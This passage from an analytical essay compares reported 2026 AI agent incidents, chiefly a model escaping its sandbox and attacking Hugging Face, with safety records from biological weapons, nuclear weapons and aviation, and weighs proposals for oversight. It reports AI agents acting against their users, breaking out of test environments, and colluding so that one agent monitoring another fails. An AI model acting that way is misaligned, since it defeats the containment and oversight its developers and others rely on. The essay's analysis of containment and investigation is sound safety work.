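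METR had called on developers in late July, The Decoder reports, to keep systematic records of such incidents and to have independent researchers lead, or at least closely review, investigations of the worst ones. Investigators would ask whether the agents might have done something worse in other circumstances, which part of their training was responsible, and whether the planned remedies would work. This would require running the models themselves, interviewing staff and searching the training data, which METR expected to take weeks or months. METR's staff at OpenAI were given interviews and many of the transcripts, but they had no access to the model or the training data, and they had less time than METR thought necessary.

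A developer could reasonably object that this much access would expose trade secrets, and that a model that has just attacked another company should stay locked away. OpenAI had withdrawn the research model from its own researchers. An investigator could protect trade secrets by working on OpenAI's premises under a duty of confidentiality. The second objection is harder to meet, because reproducing the behaviour means running the model again and trusting a sandbox to contain it.

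### Counting the incidents

Many smaller incidents preceded the July breach. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which an AI agent took steps clearly against its user's intentions. Most were less serious than the breakouts of 2026, and many did not involve a sandbox. METR collected them for the risk report it published in May.

METR's list of cases is incomplete. METR took 18 from its own tests, choosing those it found most interesting from a larger number. Another 24 came from public documents, and two came from companies that shared them anonymously. Of the 24 public cases, 21 came from Anthropic's reports on its models and three from OpenAI. Anthropic described more incidents in enough detail for METR to use, so these counts partly reflect how much each company publishes and don't reliably show how often its models misbehave. METR says it cannot rule out far more severe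 incidents that companies missed or kept to themselves.

METR also judged that routine monitoring could have caught every case on the list. This was reassuring only to the extent that companies monitored their tests, and in July OpenAI was not monitoring all of its own.

Anyone who used the list to predict what would come next would have underestimated it. Cotra wrote after the investigation that the Hugging Face incident was "orders of magnitude larger and more complex" than those documented before it, and that another jump of that size could be very dangerous. She works for an organisation that looks for this kind of behaviour, yet the scale still seems to have surprised her. She had not published odds that anyone could check, so her remark doesn't count as a failed forecast, but it suggests that worried outsiders can misjudge a model, just as the people who sell it can. Part of the reason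 is that outsiders had been extrapolating from the incidents that companies chose to reveal.

More incidents have been reported since. According to 杨's summary, the New York Times article mentions more than ten episodes in which OpenAI's models acted without instructions, including attempts to break into US government agencies' websites. Google has also disclosed such an incident. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, quotes a late-September Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic were examining tens of thousands of episodes, and adds that OpenAI had paused training of its most capable models for the second time since July. OpenAI also announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, according to 凤凰网's *美媒：OpenAI AI失控前已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (2026). On 30 September, METR's president described the Hugging Face incident and wider patterns in the industry to a US Senate subcommittee (*Chris Painter's testimony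 to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, 2026).

The reported totals of more than ten, more than 80 (in California's complaint) and tens of thousands cannot all be counts of the same thing. The largest probably includes many trivial episodes, as the American count of pathogen "releases" did. Part of the rise must come from companies searching records they had never read before. Anthropic's three incidents happened before anyone was looking, and they entered the public count only at the end of July. It is therefore impossible to tell from these totals whether escapes became more frequent during 2026, and only Anthropic's figure comes with the number of runs.

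## How far the weapons record applies to AI

The incidents of 2026 are direct evidence about AI developers, but they come from a few companies over a few months. The weapons record covers most of a century, so it is tempting to use it to predict what AI developers will get wrong next. As an argument, the comparison goes like this:

1. Weapons programs overestimated their control over what they built.
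2. The causes were general ones, such as secrecy, deadlines and a stake in the answer, and had little to do with anthrax or nerve agents in particular.
3. AI developers share those causes.
4. Therefore AI developers probably overestimate their control too.

There is fairly good evidence that some causes of overconfidence in weapons programs are also present at one or more AI developers. OpenAI's executives answered a warning about poor monitoring by citing the release schedule, and what some staff had learned about the agents did not reach the people handling a later alert. The causes are also plausibly general, because NASA made similar mistakes on a civilian program that the press followed closely. But they do not lead to disaster in every industry. Airlines also have deadlines and a stake in judging their planes safe, and their planes rarely crash.

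The weakest premise in the argument from weapons to AI is that weapons programs overestimated their control. Many had accidents, but only a handful of cases, such as the VX test that killed the Dugway sheep, left a record of what the developer believed beforehand. Arnold Wedum, who had the best data on laboratory infections, wrote openly that Fort Detrick was missing its safety targets. The record is enough to show that some programs were overconfident, but not that most were.

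### Programs without a known accident

The programs that people write about may also be unusual. In their introduction to the essay collection *Disincentivizing Bioweapons*, Nathan Paxton and Jaime Yassif cite a study of the 44 countries suspected of pursuing biological weapons since 1915. Eighteen probably never had a program, three only considered one, and 23 had or probably had one.

The best-known accidents come from four of those 23 countries: the United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and, on much weaker evidence, Japan. That is 17% of the likely programs. Counting all 44 suspected countries would lower the figure to 9%, but it would treat countries with no program as if they had run one safely.

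The record does not show that the other 19 programs were safe, because most programs were small and many did not last long. At Detrick's rate of about 0.4 infections per 100 staff per year, a program with 20 staff would average 0.4 infections in five years and have about a two in three chance of having none. A clean record at a program that size is therefore very weak evidence that it was well run.

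Hidden accidents make the count even less reliable. If outsiders hear about half of the programs that have a serious accident, the four known cases imply about eight in total. If they hear about a quarter, the total is about 16 of the 23. Nobody knows the true fraction, but so many accidents stayed hidden for years that some are probably still hidden.

Some programs are also famous for reasons other than failure. Britain and the United States opened many of their files, and defectors described the Soviet program. In all three cases, outsiders found accidents that the public had not known about. These were large programs with many chances to fail, so outsiders might not find hidden accidents in a small one.

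Selection bias is a serious problem for estimating how often developers overestimate their control, but a single well-documented case can still show how a competent organisation can misjudge a barrier.

The same problem affects arguments from other industries. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) draw lessons for AI from *Challenger*, the 2008 financial crisis and the Therac-25, a radiation machine that killed or injured several patients in the 1980s. They find the preconditions of disaster throughout the technology industry, including constant rush, weak internal controls and a culture of "no bad news". They are probably right about the industry, but nearly all their historical cases are disasters, so the cases don't show how many organisations had the same habits and came to no harm.

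### Where AI differs

An AI agent can search for a gap in its sandbox, whereas an anthrax spore gets through a gap in a filter only by chance. If a wall has a flaw in one spot out of 1,000, a spore that lands on a random spot has a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting through, while an agent that can check every spot will get through every time. An estimate of the risk of escape that assumes random faults will therefore be much too low for an agent that is trying to get out.

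Ajeya Cotra of METR, one of the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack, called relying on secure test environments alone a "losing battle." She told Axios (*AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*) that developers can strengthen their sandboxes, but that their agents will be much more capable in six months. This growth in capability makes AI harder to contain than a pathogen. It does not explain every incident, though, since Anthropic's models used a connection that was already open.

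The closest match to AI in the biological weapons record is the sender of the 2001 anthrax letters, who was probably a trusted insider. The usual barriers against a person are vetting and locks rather than filters. In 1961 Sandia, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, recommended a "two-man rule" that would prevent anyone from having access to a weapon alone. The rule works only if the two people are unlikely to conspire. Using one AI agent to watch another is a weaker safeguard if the agents cooperate, as more than a thousand did at OpenAI.

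AI developers have much better records than weapons developers. It took 15 years for anyone to publish a map of where the victims of the Sverdlovsk anthrax leak had been, and nobody outside Russia knows which equipment failed. Within weeks of the Hugging Face attack, investigators could examine what the agents had written to one another, although they needed AI help to get through it. A developer can also repeat a test thousands of times, which nobody could do with an anthrax release over a city.

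Logs can help prevent harm only if someone reads them in time. An OpenAI employee told Booth that the company carefully monitored agents on its internal coding platform but ran models under evaluation on a separate system that it did not monitor by default. The company therefore monitored its most dangerous tests less closely than its ordinary work.

New models also arrive within months, so a safety record is soon out of date. Detrick's staff took about two decades to reduce their infections, while working mostly with the same microbes. An AI developer that learns how to contain one model may have replaced it before the lesson is any use. MIRI's *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research* (2025) points out that safety engineers usually have years or decades of data and detailed models of how a process can fail, while AI companies have benchmarks. MIRI has long warned that advanced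 AI could be catastrophic, but this contrast is hard to dispute. Many test runs make up for some of the missing years if the next model behaves like the one tested.

The public heard about the 2026 incidents far sooner than it heard about most weapons accidents. The Russian government took 13 years to admit what had happened at Sverdlovsk, while OpenAI disclosed its incident eight weeks after the first sign of disallowed internet access. Anthropic had already disclosed a smaller incident in April, in which one of its models gained unauthorised access and emailed a researcher. Weapons programs had no competitors who could question them in public, but within three days of OpenAI's announcement, other AI executives were publicly demanding more details (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI promised a technical report, which it published in August.

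This comparison makes AI developers look somewhat better than they should, because it includes only the incidents they disclosed. As Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, points out in *The Hugging Face hack was just a matter of time* (2026), the disclosures by OpenAI and Hugging Face were voluntary.

Weapons programs were state secrets, and the Soviet biological weapons program was illegal after 1975. Biopreparat, which was part of that program, had no customers to lose. AI companies answer to customers, courts and investors, who can all punish a company for losing control of its models. A security specialist quoted in Klonick (2026), *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, asked why any business would trust OpenAI with sensitive data after such a failure.

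However, courts and customers need information before they can act. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) argue that AI companies disclose too little about their safety measures and testing for outsiders to verify their claims or establish who is liable for harm. Investors may also care more about speed than safety. Klonick, a law professor, thinks OpenAI's account of the July incident also served as an advertisement, because it described models so capable that they had broken out of confinement. She does not suggest that OpenAI staged the attack.

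Boeing's 737 MAX shows that commercial pressure can work against safety even in a closely regulated industry. Kroll and colleagues report that business pressure led Boeing to suppress many safety activities for a new subsystem. Boeing told regulators that the subsystem's good performance on a military tanker was sufficient evidence, but the version on the MAX worked differently in important ways, and nobody told the pilots. After fatal crashes, regulators grounded the fleet for well over a year. An AI developer would make a similar mistake if it assumed that a sandbox that contained an older model would also contain a new one.

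These differences make it easier for AI developers to discover that a barrier has failed, but harder to predict how well it will contain the next model.

### Nuclear weapons: many accidents, no explosion

Nuclear weapons are a good test of the comparison because secret government programs built them under intense time pressure, and none has ever caused an accidental nuclear explosion. The Defense Department has reported 32 serious accidents with American nuclear weapons since 1950, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Broken Arrow Accidents* (2016). That number may be too low. In an interview with Drollette (2023), the journalist Eric Schlosser argues that the government's figures on close calls cannot be trusted. The absence of a nuclear explosion is much more certain, because no government could have hidden one the way laboratories have often hidden infections.

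The record does not mean that the military judged the risk correctly. Jason Weaver, an engineer at Sandia, writes that overconfidence in existing designs and procedures held back safety for years. His *One in a Million, Given the Accident* describes an early military study that estimated a one in five chance of an accidental hydrogen bomb explosion in any decade with weapons loaded on aircraft. The study treated an accidental atomic bomb explosion as certain. Yet after later accidents the military told the public that the chances were "so remote that they can be ruled out completely".

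Some officials may therefore have known that the public statements were too confident. But designs had changed since the study, and its figures seem to have been too high, because no bomb of either kind went off. It is one of the few official estimates from any weapons program that probably overstated the danger.

In January 1961 a B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two hydrogen bombs. The break-up and fall damaged or activated three of the four safety mechanisms on one of them. A Sandia engineer later concluded that a single switch had prevented a catastrophe. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History notes that experts still disagree, and some think the bomb was never close to exploding. Either way, fewer barriers held than the designers had intended.

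In 1968 Carl Walske, a Defense Department official, limited the acceptable chance of an accidental nuclear explosion to one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime in normal conditions, and one in a million for a weapon caught in an accident. Sandia's new safety department soon found that nobody could calculate whether the existing weapons met these limits, because too few had been in accidents. By the rule of three, 32 accidents without an explosion are consistent with a risk as high as about 9% per accident, tens of thousands of times the limit. The record is even weaker evidence of safety because some of those accidents involved early weapons that were not carrying their nuclear material.

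Sandia's engineers responded by burning and crushing parts in tests. Switches, wires and circuit boards that designers had relied on behaved unpredictably, which shocked even the safety staff. The engineers then redesigned the weapons to fail safely without anyone acting. For example, they included an essential part that would stop working in a fire before the protective barriers gave way, leaving the weapon unable to detonate.

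Even by 1990, only half of the stockpile had the new features. A history by William Stevens, a former Sandia safety official, describes the resistance (National Security Archive, 2022). When Sandia reported in 1974 that seven types of weapon had safety problems, officials mostly delayed, and some reacted angrily to a display of burned parts. It took congressional hearings and a newspaper story to get one of the worst weapons off bombers on alert in 1990.

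The bomb designers had some advantages over a biological weapons laboratory. An official outside the design laboratories set a numerical safety limit, and a permanent group of engineers had the job of proving the designs unsafe. Detrick had Wedum's group but no comparable limit, and it had to ration its best cabinets. The designers' task was also easier in that a bomb sits idle for nearly all its life, whereas laboratory workers have to open the containers and handle what is inside.

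An AI model is more like the pathogen in the laboratory than a bomb, because it has to run to be useful. OpenAI says it can stop its most capable research models quickly, but only after somebody gives the instruction. The nearest equivalent to the bombs' fail-safe parts would be a sandbox that automatically stops every agent if its monitoring fails.

AI companies could copy the stable standards more directly. The military's basic safety standards for nuclear weapons have remained largely unchanged for nearly 60 years, according to the Air Force Safety Center's *Not Your Grandfather's Nukes*. An engineer whose design fails such a standard cannot rewrite it to pass, though a standard that old could be out of date. Civilian nuclear power has also long made developers justify their claims. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases for this purpose in 1965, according to *Clear,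 Compelling Arguments* (2026), and AI developers are only now working out how to write them.

Stevens himself did not think the reforms had settled the matter. He wrote that the public should realise that the risks "cannot be zero and cannot ever be really known".

### Airliners: independent investigation

Airlines can support their safety claims with far more data than anyone has for nuclear weapons. IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, counted 51 accidents, eight of them fatal, in 38.7 million flights in 2025. Fatal accidents averaged one per 5.6 million flights over the five years to 2025, compared with one per 3.5 million over the five years to 2016. IATA has an interest in making flying look safe, but outsiders can check its figures, because crashes are hard to hide and the number of flights is well known.

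Aviation accident investigators also do not work for the airline or the manufacturer. Congress requires the National Transportation Safety Board, an independent federal agency, to investigate every civil aviation accident in the United States, according to the agency's *FY2027 Budget Submission*. Weapons laboratories, by contrast, usually investigated themselves, and OpenAI helped set the terms for its outside investigators.

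Independent investigation has limits, because authorities can fail to act on warnings. On 29 January 2025 an Army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan airport in Washington. The NTSB (2026) issued 74 findings and 50 recommendations. According to Firehouse's *NTSB Cites 'Systemic' Flaws in Deadly D.C. Mid-Air Collision*, NTSB investigators found thousands of earlier occasions on which airliners and helicopters had come too close near the airport. A working group set up after a 2013 near miss in the same place had recommended moving or removing the helicopter route. The authorities had the near-miss data and the right recommendation but did not act on either.

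Many countries also fail to finish their investigations. IATA found that governments had completed only 63% of the reports that an international treaty requires on accidents from 2019 to 2023. Africa had the lowest completion rate, 19%, and the highest accident rate in 2025. Missing reports alone don't explain the differences in accident rates, because Russia and its neighbours completed 81% and still had about twice the world's average rate. Older aircraft, poor runways and a small number of flights could affect these figures.

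Aviation shows that an industry with deadlines, competitors and shareholders can keep getting safer when outsiders count its failures and publish the causes. This may not be enough on its own, because aviation has also had decades of experience with machines that change slowly, and its passengers can refuse to fly. AI developers could adopt outside investigation more easily than weapons programs could have, since their logs already contain much of what investigators need.

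### The argument over analogies

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, used to audit systems in nuclear plants and later worked on safety at OpenAI as a contractor. She told Booth that what counts as safe in a nuclear plant is "so different from what big tech considers safe". Nuclear plants often physically disconnect critical systems from the internet. Khlaaf said OpenAI's test environment was not truly sealed, because it was connected to a service for downloading software.

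Khlaaf's main objection is about who decides how much risk is acceptable. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) revisits the work of Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found risk analysis. Starr thought that in a democracy, technical experts should measure a risk and society should decide whether to accept it. For nuclear power, he recommended an upper limit of about 100 deaths per million people per year, close to the everyday risks that people already accept. By this standard, OpenAI's "acceptable levels" are a problem partly because OpenAI gives no number and partly because it chose the wording itself.

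Khlaaf and Myers West reject another nuclear comparison, that AI development is an arms race. They argue that AI is not itself a weapon and that companies use the idea of a race to justify lower safety standards. Readers can reject this comparison and still accept the one about barriers, because whether an organisation checks its barriers is a separate question from whether two countries are racing.

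People in AI safety disagree about how much engineering practice can carry over to AI. In 2021 Joshua Achiam, who later became OpenAI's head of mission alignment, said that rejecting other fields' safety practices was "one of the dumbest mistakes" smart people had made. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who had worked alongside engineers building guidance systems and spacecraft parts, replied in *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* that those engineers knew exactly what each part had to do and in what conditions. But if someone asks a very capable AI to start and run a company, he argued, nobody can write down the right action for every situation, because the point is for the AI to think of things that nobody else has.

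Byrnes still thinks advanced AI needs this standard of engineering and no company is close to meeting it. A car that is 99.99% reliable on a dry indoor track may fail in cold rain, and he expects a similar gap between the conditions an AI is tested in and those it will eventually act in.

His objection is strong when it concerns what a model should do, but weaker when it concerns containment. "Nothing in this sandbox can reach the internet" is a clear specification, and Anthropic could have checked whether it was true before its tests began. It is still hard to specify the agent that will test the barrier, since the next one may be able to do things its developer has not thought of.

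Toner compares AI companies with laboratories that handle deadly pathogens and plants that handle toxic chemicals, where governments oversee the work inside as well as the products sold. She suggests running the current pre-release tests regularly, perhaps every quarter, on the best model a company has internally. In the longer run, she thinks AI regulators could learn from banking, where teams of government examiners work inside the largest banks.

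Andrea Miotti of ControlAI, a group that campaigns against extinction risks from AI, goes further. Klonick reports that he likened frontier models to biological weapons and renewed his call for an international ban on superintelligent AI. This comparison is weaker because it concerns the technology rather than the people in charge of it. Nixon could give up biological weapons without losing much, since they were unpredictable and the United States had other weapons. Companies and governments expect enormous benefits from advanced AI, so they would find it much harder to give up.

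Klonick thinks such comparisons make AI look like an almost unstoppable machine, and so steer lawmakers towards the wrong remedies, such as a legal power to shut it down. She argues that the evidence points to "ordinary firms that cut corners", and that Congress should require incident reports, independent audits and security standards for internal tests, and make firms liable for harm to others. Toner also wants outsiders to oversee internal work and companies to share what they learn from incidents. The two disagree about how alarming the models are, but their proposals overlap a great deal, and none depends on AI being as dangerous as anthrax.

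Other critics object to comparisons with nuclear war. CISAC's *Today's AI Threat*, a commentary from a Stanford research centre, calls it a "misleadingly simple analogy" to equate the dangers of AI with the sudden effects of a nuclear attack. This is a fair objection to claims about how AI might cause harm, but it has little bearing on whether a company will misjudge its own safeguards.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics of the analogy often say that AI is general-purpose, hard to detect and developed quickly by private companies. Hatz accepts these differences but argues that a comparison can be useful without a close match, because finding out why an old remedy would fail is also a lesson. She also repeats other scholars' warning that a single historical case has no control group. For example,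 nobody can test how long the unsafe weapons would have stayed on the bombers without the congressional hearings of 1990.
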